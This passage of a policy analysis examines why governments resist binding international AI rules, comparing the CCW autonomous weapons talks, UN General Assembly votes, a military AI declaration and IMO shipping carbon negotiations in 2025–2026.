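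However, helping countries use AI does not limit the most capable systems, and China has accepted no such limit. A State Council plan of August 2025 aims to raise the use of AI agents and new smart devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. China has also proposed a separate organisation, which is hard to reconcile with its view that the UN should have the central role. Chinese officials present the organisation as a supplement to the UN, but it is more likely to confirm American suspicions that China wants to write the rules itself.

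### Fear of falling behind

Vance told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). Trump likewise described AI as a race at the General Assembly in September 2026, and said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot".

This argument is the strongest of the five when only one side observes a limit. If the American lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, a three-month pause by the United States alone would use up half of it. If both sides accepted a rule and one secretly broke it, the cheat would gain an advantage. American officials also expect military AI to save lives. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, argued that it would reduce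 unintentional harm by giving commanders a better picture of their surroundings.

None of this counts against a limit that both sides observe and can check. If the American lead is as large as Trump claims, the United States also has more time for testing than China does. On the day of Trump's General Assembly speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres compared the situation to the Cold War, when rivals accepted that they had to manage a shared danger to their existence. A training run on ordinary servers is much harder to see from outside than missile silos, which satellites could count, but the Cold War shows that intense rivals can reach an agreement.

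### How China restricts its own companies

Warnings about losing the race often assume that Chinese companies face no comparable restrictions. In fact they face some that American companies do not.

Under measures in force since August 2023, any company offering generative AI to the public in mainland China has duties concerning its training data and the content its system produces. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered about 300 services. Technical guidance published that year told companies how to prepare:

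- They should write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers should be acceptable.
- They should write at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and it should refuse at least 95% of those sampled.
- They should write at least 500 questions that the model ought to answer, and it should refuse no more than 5% of those sampled.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The American federal government has no equivalent approval process, and its scheme for early access to new models is voluntary.

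But these Chinese rules mainly control the content that reaches the public. The first group of risks in the guidance covers violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overturn the political system. The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally without going through this process. None of these measures caps the size of a training run. The regulator also softened the 2023 measures before they took effect. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final text calls for effective steps to make it more accurate.

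The claim that rivals are unrestricted is therefore wrong for releasing a chatbot but much closer to the truth for developing a frontier model. US export controls on advanced chips may well be the tightest limit on China's largest training runs, but the United States has licensed sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA.

### Fear that the wrong people will write the rules

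The American representative told the General Assembly in February 2026 that her country would not hand authority to bodies "that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". She said these regimes wanted to impose "their vision of controlled surveillance societies". Vance had warned in Paris that working with such regimes on technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The concern predates the Trump administration. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, the United States warned against using the technology to censor or repress people.

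China's test guidance gives the argument some force because it treats political dissent as a safety risk. An international standard requiring AI output to be "safe" could therefore mean blocking bomb-making instructions in one country and criticism of the government in another. Negotiators could meet this objection by defining the danger narrowly. For example, a duty to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would give governments very little basis for censorship.

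The evidence that authoritarian states control the UN's scientific panel is thin. AP reports that Guterres chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, and that two are American and two Chinese. The American representative called the selection "non-transparent". Ukraine also doubted the panel's independence and abstained over a Russian member, whom it accused of close ties to Russian state institutions. The United Kingdom supported the panel and urged its members to publish their rules for using evidence and settling disagreements.

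Staying away may also increase the Chinese influence the United States fears. The White House's AI plan calls for countering that influence in international bodies, which is hard to do from outside them. Panama's foreign minister told the Security Council in 2025 that if governments failed to act, those who put control before equity would fill the gaps.

The United States prefers to work with countries it considers like-minded. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that on 15 November 2026 the United States signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. Two of them, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, are monarchies where voters do not choose the government. The United States therefore seems to choose partners at least as much for their alignment with it as for being democracies.

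Vance also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. A small developer may struggle to pay for tests that a large one can afford. The question became more pressing in September 2026, when Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were going to the UN to ask for the oversight Trump had rejected. The question is a fair one to ask of a particular proposal, but a rule that applied only to the largest training runs would fall mainly on companies like Anthropic and OpenAI.

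### Fixing rules too early

Vance also argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He said that some small companies had blocked European users to avoid the cost of complying with the EU's data protection law. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised his speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the principle that companies should not need approval to release new products.

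Setting rules too early is a bigger problem for treaties than for domestic laws, because any party can refuse an amendment. Thresholds based on computing power can quickly fail to capture the models they were meant to cover. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most capable models in the world when it appeared in January 2025, yet it fell well below the EU AI Act's default threshold for extra duties. The European Commission can apply those duties to such a model anyway, but a treaty might not give anyone the same power.

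But waiting has its own risks. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that governments can still change a technology's course early in its life but do not yet know enough about its effects. Once they know more, industries and habits have grown up around it and change is expensive. Axios (2025) warned that if AI disasters happen, the United States may not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with them.

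Some early rules would also give governments knowledge they lack. If developers had to report serious accidents, officials would have better evidence on whether stricter limits were necessary. The argument from timing is therefore weak against reporting requirements or a limit that expires after a few years, though it is fairly good against detailed technical limits in a treaty that is hard to amend.

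Trump has also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, telling the General Assembly in September 2026 that the people who now warn about AI had predicted that "we'll all be dead in 12 years" from global warming. Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* points out that the 2018 report he seemed to have in mind made no such prediction, and that the world has continued to warm. Even if a climate forecast had failed, that would be weak evidence about AI.

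Russia has used the argument about timing more narrowly. Polyansky thought it was too early for the Security Council to take up AI, and suggested discussing its military aspects in forums open to all states. Preferring a wider membership is reasonable, but a government that wanted talks to continue without a result would also say this.

### Existing law and voluntary measures

Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would deal with harm from AI through its existing justice system. Kratsios told the Security Council that Washington had worked with developers on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software weaknesses and clarified which laws the police and prosecutors could already use. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies followed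 within days.

Existing law covers a lot, and together with voluntary arrangements it may be enough for ordinary harms. Fraud remains a crime when the fraudster uses a chatbot, and a court can hold a company responsible for a dangerous product without a special law on AI. A government can also revise a voluntary testing arrangement in weeks, whereas a treaty amendment can take years.

Courts mostly act after the damage, though, and no judgment can recall open weights (those a developer publishes for anyone to download) once thousands of people have copied them. A company could also abandon a voluntary commitment when a competitor threatened to overtake it, which is when the commitment would matter most. Foreign governments have no part in these arrangements, and so cannot rely on them when deciding whether to restrain their own companies.

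In the weapons talks, Russia argues that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. That law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. These duties apply whatever weapon an army uses, so a commander who launched a machine unable to make the distinction would break the law. Supporters of a treaty reply that the law leaves open how much human judgment each attack requires, and that nobody may be clearly responsible when a machine behaves in a way its operators could not foresee. Guterres wants states to settle the matter by forbidding machines to make life-and-death decisions. Russia's argument also helps little outside war, because humanitarian law does not regulate how a company trains or releases a civilian model.

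Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, thought that both Trump and Guterres encouraged people to take sides. In his view, the useful debate is about which mechanisms would give people control over powerful autonomous systems.

### Opposed and conditionally willing states

A government that resists a rule might be an opposed state, which would prefer no rule even if its rival would accept one. It might instead be a conditionally willing state, which would refuse to restrain itself alone but accept a limit if its rival did too. Better inspections or a rival's offer could win over a conditionally willing state but not an opposed one.

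The table ranks four outcomes for three states, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The tempted and cooperative states are both conditionally willing.

| Outcome | Opposed | Tempted | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states restrain themselves | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Only the rival restrains itself | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither restrains itself | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Only this state restrains itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the rival is racing ahead, all three do better by racing too, because the worst outcome for each is to hold back alone. An observer who watches them race therefore learns nothing about which kind of state each one is.

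An agreement would separate a cooperative state from an opposed one only if the cooperative state trusted its rival enough to sign. If the ranks are treated as amounts, and the cooperative state thinks its rival will keep a promise with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better only if *p* is above one half. A cooperative state that puts the chance at 40% will therefore refuse to sign, just as an opposed state would.

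The tempted state would most like to cheat. Suppose inspectors catch cheating with probability *q*, after which the rival goes back to racing. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 and breaking it is worth 4(1 − *q*) + 2*q* on average, so the state has a reason to comply only if *q* is above one half. The opposed state would refuse even if inspectors caught every violation, because it gets 3 from mutual freedom and only 2 from mutual restraint.

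Governments also have reasons to disguise their position. An opposed government that expects its rival to refuse a rule can avoid blame by claiming it would accept the rule if the rival did. A willing one may pretend to be opposed to get a better offer. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel a planned deployment of American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range missiles. Critics suspected that some of his officials liked the offer because they expected Moscow to reject it. Moscow did reject it, but six years later Mikhail Gorbachev accepted similar terms, and the two countries signed a treaty.

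A government's reasons partly indicate whether it is reluctant or opposed. Of the five arguments, only the fear of falling behind would lose most of its force if China accepted and observed the same limit. Objections about sovereignty, timing and existing law would remain, and the fear of authoritarian influence might grow. Most of the American case therefore sounds like that of an opposed state. Nonzero's critical commentary *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* notes that Trump rejects global governance in general, not only for AI. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's attitude.

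Trump's later statements make the US position less clear. In early October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. On 19 November he told Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow "globalist regulation", but he also called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He then spoke of joint guardrails with Xi. He may oppose a global body yet be willing, under certain conditions, to make a bargain with China, and these positions don't contradict each other.

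China sounds more willing, but its statements have required little of it so far. As long as the United States refuses a global limit, China can support international oversight without having to accept inspectors. As the country that is behind, China also has more to gain from a rule that holds the leader back, so its support could reflect concern about safety, a wish to catch up, or both.

A country's preferences can also change with its politicians. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed by consensus. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She does not speak for the government, but a future administration might rank the outcomes differently from the current one.

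A small reciprocal offer would reveal more about a government's willingness to accept limits than further speeches would. The United States could, for example, offer to admit Chinese inspectors to one named data centre if China opened a similar one. A government opposed to limits would have little reason to agree, but a willing one might also refuse, to protect its secrets, so a refusal would be ambiguous. The two sides could reduce that doubt by changing the inspection method but not the limit, and seeing whether the objection changed.

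## Does the consensus rule cause the blocking, or does the power of the states?

If a reluctant state can block an agreement only because the rules require consensus, supporters can take the subject to a body that votes. But if the state can block it because of its own power, a vote may only produce a text that the state ignores or deters other governments from supporting. Four sets of talks in 2025 and 2026 involved many of the same governments but used different decision rules, so comparing them gives some idea of how much each cause contributes.

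### Autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2025

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. They also reviewed the rules on landmines under it in the 1990s. The CCW has separate protocols on particular weapons, and each party must obey only those it has accepted. Its 128 parties make every decision by consensus, including those about the agenda. They adopted their most recent protocol in 2003.

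The rule has become stricter in practice. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually gone from an aspiration to "a requirement without which action is impossible". Many international bodies let a majority settle procedural disputes, but the CCW does not. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and much of what outsiders know about the final negotiations comes from his reporting.

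Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the parties then set up a formal expert group open to every party. *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (Klare, 2018) reported that the United States and Russia thwarted a move towards binding limits in August 2018. The group did agree on some principles in 2019, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The December 2021 review conference agreed only to keep talking. Fortune (2021) quoted a campaigner who said that technology was beginning to outpace diplomacy.

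In November 2023 the parties gave the group three more years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore list what an agreement might contain, but could not write one or decide whether it would be binding. It met for ten days a year. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, had called for a finished treaty by 2026. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the new mandate would use up all the time until that deadline without any negotiation, which is what happened.

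Much of the work in 2025 went into definitions. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most other states wanted to drop it, because the rules might otherwise not cover weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the rules to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack a target by themselves, so that guided missiles would be excluded. New Zealand, the United Kingdom and others thought that requiring all three functions would exclude too many weapons. The United States accepted human control and judgment as useful guidance but denied that the law of war already requires them.

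These arguments help determine which weapons a later treaty would cover, so governments had good reason to care about them. They also allow a government that dislikes the whole project to take part for years without refusing anything. Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a government is negotiating carefully or stalling.

By September 2025, 42 parties had said they were ready to negotiate. But the annual meeting of all the parties that November lasted 31 minutes, according to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

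### The expert report of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a UN committee, according to the United Nations transcript. The session ran into the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch (2026) says that certain states, including Russia and the United States, had insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. It lists what went:

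- references to the design and development of weapons
- all international law except the law of war
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The cuts matter for weapons that use AI. Engineers decide much of what an autonomous weapon will do before a soldier switches it on, and a rule that leaves out design affects those decisions only indirectly. Human rights law governs what police may do in peacetime, so a text limited to the law of war does not cover police who buy the same weapon. Traceability would help investigators find out why a system attacked a particular person.

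Some of the substance survived in the report, which describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. The Dutch foreign minister welcomed the agreement, which The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch also thought the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By then 76 states supported starting negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

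### Where the 2028 target came from

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW hold 25 days of negotiations and produce a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, circulated a draft mandate that added a year. It allowed 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol due by the end, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

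The United States wanted a five-year process leading to non-binding guidelines, while the ICRC wanted binding rules within a year. The 2028 date was therefore already a compromise before the conference opened, and it was closer to what supporters of a treaty wanted. The date stayed the same at the conference, but what governments had to finish by then changed.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

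Russia began by seeking to limit observers to a single speaking slot at the end of the day, and to be able to stop them if a state complained that they were being political. As a result, two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November ended without adopting their agendas. Russia was targeting the European Union, which attends as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine.

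On 16 November Russia blocked the review conference's agenda on the same ground, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports. No other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, and the United States had criticised Russia's conditions the week before. Delegates moved into informal sessions so they could still discuss the weapons.

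A clear majority then supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states preferred a one-year deadline. The table follows the wording as described in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| Time | What governments would do | What they would produce | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" | Mainly a clarification of existing law, with new rules "where necessary" |
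| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" | Existing law, measures to apply it, and further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then simply an instrument | Binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An "instrument" | "Prohibitions and restrictions" |
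| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An "instrument" | Left open |

On Thursday the alternatives were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" came from the expert group's old mandate, so choosing it would have sent governments back to the task they had just finished.

On Friday a diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively resisting a process centred on negotiation, according to the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV. Løvold heard that the head of the Russian delegation had said he lacked instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator who cannot make a concession is often in a stronger position than one who can. The other delegations were able to give way on Friday night, so the text moved towards the position of the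 Russians, who said they could not.

In his headline, Løvold also blames the United States, which had helped weaken the September report and got something close to what it wanted in November. But the refusals he reports from the last night came from Russia. The United States may have objected in private, or it may not have needed to object while Russia was doing so.

### What the final wording allows

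Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" left the legal form open. Any protocol to the CCW is a binding treaty for the states that accept it, while an instrument can be a treaty, a set of guidelines or a mixture of the two. The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which is close to the opening words of the convention's full title, would have committed governments to forbidding or limiting something. Without it, an instrument that only restated existing law would meet the mandate.

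The loss of the word "negotiate" may matter least. In December 2019, at Russia's own suggestion, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. The verb leaves room for a treaty on autonomous weapons too. But unlike the cybercrime mandate, which called for a convention, the Geneva mandate does not specify the end product.

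A state that opposes binding rules will also have more chances to block them, because both the work and any decision in 2028 to adopt the result as a protocol require consensus. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass was "half full or half empty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. She urged governments to start work the following Monday on as strong an instrument as possible.

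### Why supporters of a treaty accepted it

Consensus also gave the treaty's supporters a veto. Days earlier, at the climate talks in Antalya, the EU and others had used theirs to reject a text they thought too weak. That refusal left the climate commitment from Dubai in place. In Geneva, however, the expert group's mandate was running out, so a refusal would have left the CCW with no process on autonomous weapons, and starting one later would have needed Russia's consent too. A diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse, the Greek outlet InfoCom reported.

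Stop Killer Robots had argued before the conference that governments should reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources". Whether it was right depends on what governments would do over the next two years if the CCW were not occupying them. Bruun and colleagues observed that states were cautious in other forums while the expert group worked, because they were waiting for its result. If that happens again, a weak mandate could delay a treaty more than an open failure would have. If few governments were ready to start elsewhere, they lose little by accepting the mandate, and it keeps the military powers in the talks.

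In 2025 most states still thought the CCW was the best forum for addressing autonomous weapons, although they knew they could take the subject to the General Assembly or conclude a treaty outside the UN, as they had with landmines. They accepted a consensus rule that lets Russia and the United States block agreement because a treaty without those countries would not restrain their armies. The rule's force therefore came partly from the power of the states it protects.

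### What a vote would have changed

Three weeks before the conference, most of the same governments had voted on nearly the same question. On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers.

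Judging by the tally, a mandate to "negotiate" would almost certainly have passed in Geneva under a two-thirds rule. About 67 of the UN's 193 members are outside the CCW. Even if all of them voted for the resolution, at least 96 of the 163 votes in favour came from CCW parties, more than the 86 needed for two-thirds of the CCW's 128 parties.

A mandate for a binding protocol is less certain, because the Assembly's resolution referred only to "an instrument". Counts of support for binding rules vary with the question. IBTimes UK cites a report that at least 50 countries wanted a strict timetable for them, while Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 were pushing for their quick adoption. Nearly 100 votes would be enough for two-thirds of the parties, but 50 would fall short unless many of the other parties abstained.

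Russia's veto in Geneva therefore depended on the consensus rule. Russia persuaded nobody to join it over the observers, and only four other states voted with it in New York. Public accounts don't show that it had threatened the treaty's supporters with penalties. In a body that voted, Russia would probably have lost the vote on the word "negotiate" and then stayed out of whatever the others wrote.

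The resulting protocol might not have saved many lives. Russia, the United States and Israel all develop or use weapons with autonomous functions, and none would have had to accept it. A vote could have given supporters a better text, but Russia would still have decided how its army uses drones.

### A declaration nobody could block

In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in Spain on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. Any government could sign the summit's declaration, and none could stop others from signing. Asia Financial reports that 35 signed, including Canada, France, Germany, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States and China did not sign.

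The declaration contains 20 non-binding principles. Signatories affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, encourage clear chains of command, and agree on the importance of testing and training. They also agree to share information about how they supervise military AI, "where consistent with national security".

The open declaration was cautious even though no government could veto it, and 50 of the 85 governments did not sign. This suggests that the consensus rule is not the main cause of weak agreements. The organisers still needed signatures, and the exception for national security looks like an attempt to keep some. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies.

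About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had supported a more modest text in Seoul in 2024. The fall to 35 countries fits the trade-off between depth and breadth, because the new principles were more specific. American policy had also changed, and several people at the summit said that tension between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. The two explanations are hard to separate because the text and the American government changed between the same two summits.

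The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. No voting procedure removes this difficulty, because a government that fears falling behind China will hesitate to sign a declaration that China has not signed, whether or not China could have vetoed it.

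### What the General Assembly's votes achieve

The General Assembly can outvote a great power, and it has done so repeatedly on AI. In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the members of the scientific panel on AI and lost by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. Paraguay voted with the United States, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations record. Mexico and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that a vote was held at all.

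The panel started work despite American opposition. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the appointments, so the decision rule clearly made a difference here. But the panel cannot regulate anyone, so losing the vote did the United States little harm.

The Assembly's resolutions on military AI are similar. In December 2025 it adopted one on autonomous weapons by 164 to 6 and another on wider military uses by 167 to 5. The United States voted against the autonomous weapons resolution after supporting it a year earlier, which Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the change of administration. That resolution merely encouraged more exchanges. The one on wider uses arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva, where participants discussed ideas ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge. A majority could arrange the talks but could not make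 the participants agree, and Arms Control Association (2026) reports that they reached no consensus on any measure.

In late November 2026 Russia used the voting rule to advance its own draft resolution on AI governance. The Assembly's committee on economic development approved it by 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development, and covers support for the scientific panel and the policy dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the opponents' reasons. The United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The EU said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had mainly procedural objections.

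Russia insisted in Geneva that nothing could go ahead without its consent. A few days later, it won a vote on a text despite objections from 57 governments. The British delegate said the vote showed there was no consensus, an argument Russia might have made in Geneva. The sides had almost swapped positions, which suggests that governments value consensus most when they expect to lose a vote.

A "no" vote also does not necessarily mean that a state opposes rules on AI. Norway and Japan voted against this draft, and the EU has the world's most extensive AI law. Mexico voted in favour but asked the sponsors to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given. Zambia abstained because poor countries had no secured funding to take part in the next dialogue. Even the American vote is weaker evidence of opposition to AI rules than it might seem, because the United States voted the same week against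 a text on sand and dust storms that mentioned meetings in Tehran.

Of the governments that voted for or against, 58% supported the Russian draft, enough for a simple majority but not for two-thirds. The draft now goes to the full Assembly, whose resolution would be only a recommendation. A process that starts with a small majority can still succeed. The Assembly launched the cybercrime talks in 2019 by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions. The governments that lost that vote stayed to negotiate, and the Assembly adopted the finished convention without a vote five years later.

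### A carbon price for ships

Unlike the General Assembly, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, can turn a majority's decision into binding law without asking each government to ratify it. This makes its talks on greenhouse gases the hardest test of whether voting overcomes states' reluctance.

The IMO controls pollution from ships mainly through a treaty called MARPOL. Its environment committee first approves a draft amendment, by simple majority if members insist on a vote. The parties to MARPOL can then adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The adopted amendment takes effect unless objections come in time from at least a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A party can declare that it does not accept the change, but its ships may still have to comply in the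 ports of countries that do.

The committee approved the Net-Zero Framework in April 2025 by 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions, after the United States had walked out of the talks. The framework would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which according to PortNews (2026) produce over 85% of the industry's emissions. It would limit emissions per unit of energy and tighten the limits over time. A ship that exceeded its limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund that would, among other things, help developing countries make their shipping cleaner. Several Pacific island states abstained because they thought the framework too weak. They had wanted a flat charge on all emissions.

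The supporters had 80% of the votes cast for or against, well above the two-thirds they would need to adopt it. Before the adoption meeting that October, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a global fee, WSOC-TV reports. At the meeting, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions.

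At least 14 of the 63 governments that had approved the framework in April therefore did not vote against the delay in October. China voted for the delay, and Greece and Cyprus broke with the rest of the EU by abstaining. If the same governments had then split the same way on adoption, the framework would have received 49 of 106 votes, when it needed 71. Some governments that wanted more time might still have supported the framework, but holding the vote to find out would have been risky.

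The American threats were probably an important cause of the change, given their timing and severity, but they are unlikely to explain every vote. Greece has one of the largest merchant fleets in the world, whose owners had their own reasons to dislike the charge, and China does not usually give way to threats over visas. Governments that disliked the cost may have found it easier to say so once the United States was leading the opposition.

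The procedure also favoured delay. Supporters needed a two-thirds majority to adopt the framework, while opponents needed only a simple majority to postpone it. No single state had a veto at the IMO, but the United States and Saudi Arabia could delay the framework by swaying a few dozen governments.

### The second postponement

The framework still had broad support when the talks resumed in late 2026. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) lists the EU, China, Brazil and small island states among its backers, and describes its opponents as largely oil-producing countries. Five days of preparatory negotiations in November failed to settle the differences.

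The committee had planned to meet from 30 November to 3 December and reserve 4 December for the adjourned adoption session. PortNews reports that the IMO instead extended the committee's meeting to 4 December, which took up the reserved day. Governments could delay a binding rule just by changing the timetable, and they left London without voting on adoption.

A new text emerged from the talks as the likely basis for the next round, in April 2027. It replaces the framework's two tiers of emission limits with a single tier that would later split into two, but sets no date for the split and no values for the limits. It would also let a shipping company that missed its target invest in clean shipping projects, and potentially earn a return, instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A delegate told Carbon Brief that small island states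 would be the last to benefit, because companies would pick profitable projects.

This kind of dilution is usually blamed on consensus, but the International Maritime Organization (IMO) can vote. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries backed the core design of the IMO's framework and that a handful prevented progress. The institute's ocean director, Tom Pickerell, warned that "in pursuit of consensus" governments could trade away what they had agreed in 2025. Supporters may have doubted that they still had a two-thirds majority, or feared that a rule adopted by a narrow margin would fail once the United States began to punish countries for enforcing it.

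WSOC-TV reports that even if governments adopt the rules in 2027, the rules could not take effect before 2029, two years later than planned, and the first year of compliance could be 2030. A large ship lasts about 25 years, so one ordered during the delay could still be burning oil in the 2050s. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said the week had brought the organisation "one step closer" to a framework. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, called the week disappointing and raised the possibility of a case at the International Court of Justice.

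### What the four forums have in common

| Forum | Decision rule | Result | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW review conference, November 2026 | Consensus | Agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 | None yet, and the legal form is open |
| Military AI summit, February 2026 | Each state chooses whether to sign | 35 of 85 signed, without the United States or China | None |
| General Assembly, scientific panel, February 2026 | Majority vote | Members appointed, 117–2–2 | The panel can only advise |
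| General Assembly committee, Russian draft, November 2026 | Simple majority | Approved, 79–57–47 | A recommendation, if the Assembly adopts it |
| IMO, Net-Zero Framework, 2025 and 2026 | Simple majority to approve or adjourn, two-thirds to adopt | Approved 63–16–24, adjourned 57–49–21, then postponed again without an adoption vote | Binding if adopted and not enough parties object |

No row in the table shows a majority imposing a binding rule on a reluctant great power. Majorities prevailed against the United States only where the decision was not binding. This is partly a selection effect, because governments let majorities decide in bodies whose decisions are not binding and keep stronger protections where they are. Comparing forums therefore exaggerates the effect of the decision rule itself.

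Two narrower comparisons are more informative. Within a month, governments considered whether to negotiate on autonomous weapons by vote in New York and by consensus in Geneva. Their views had hardly changed between the meetings, yet 163 states voted in favour in New York and the Geneva text did not include the word "negotiate". The lower stakes in New York explain some of the difference, but it is still good evidence that the rule matters. At the IMO, the rules and the framework stayed the same from April to October 2025, but the pressure from the United States changed. States backed the framework by a margin of 47 votes in April, then voted to postpone it by a margin of 8 in October.

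The two reluctant states also had different kinds of leverage. Russia depended on the consensus rule, since it could not win a vote on autonomous weapons and had little to threaten or offer the countries that wanted a treaty. The United States could threaten access to its market and territory, which it can do under any rule and on any subject. It can still fail to persuade, as the 117 votes for the scientific panel show, though it put far less effort into stopping the panel. Russia has also had leverage that did not depend on a consensus rule. Once the United States had left Kyoto, the treaty's threshold could not be met without Russia's share of emissions.

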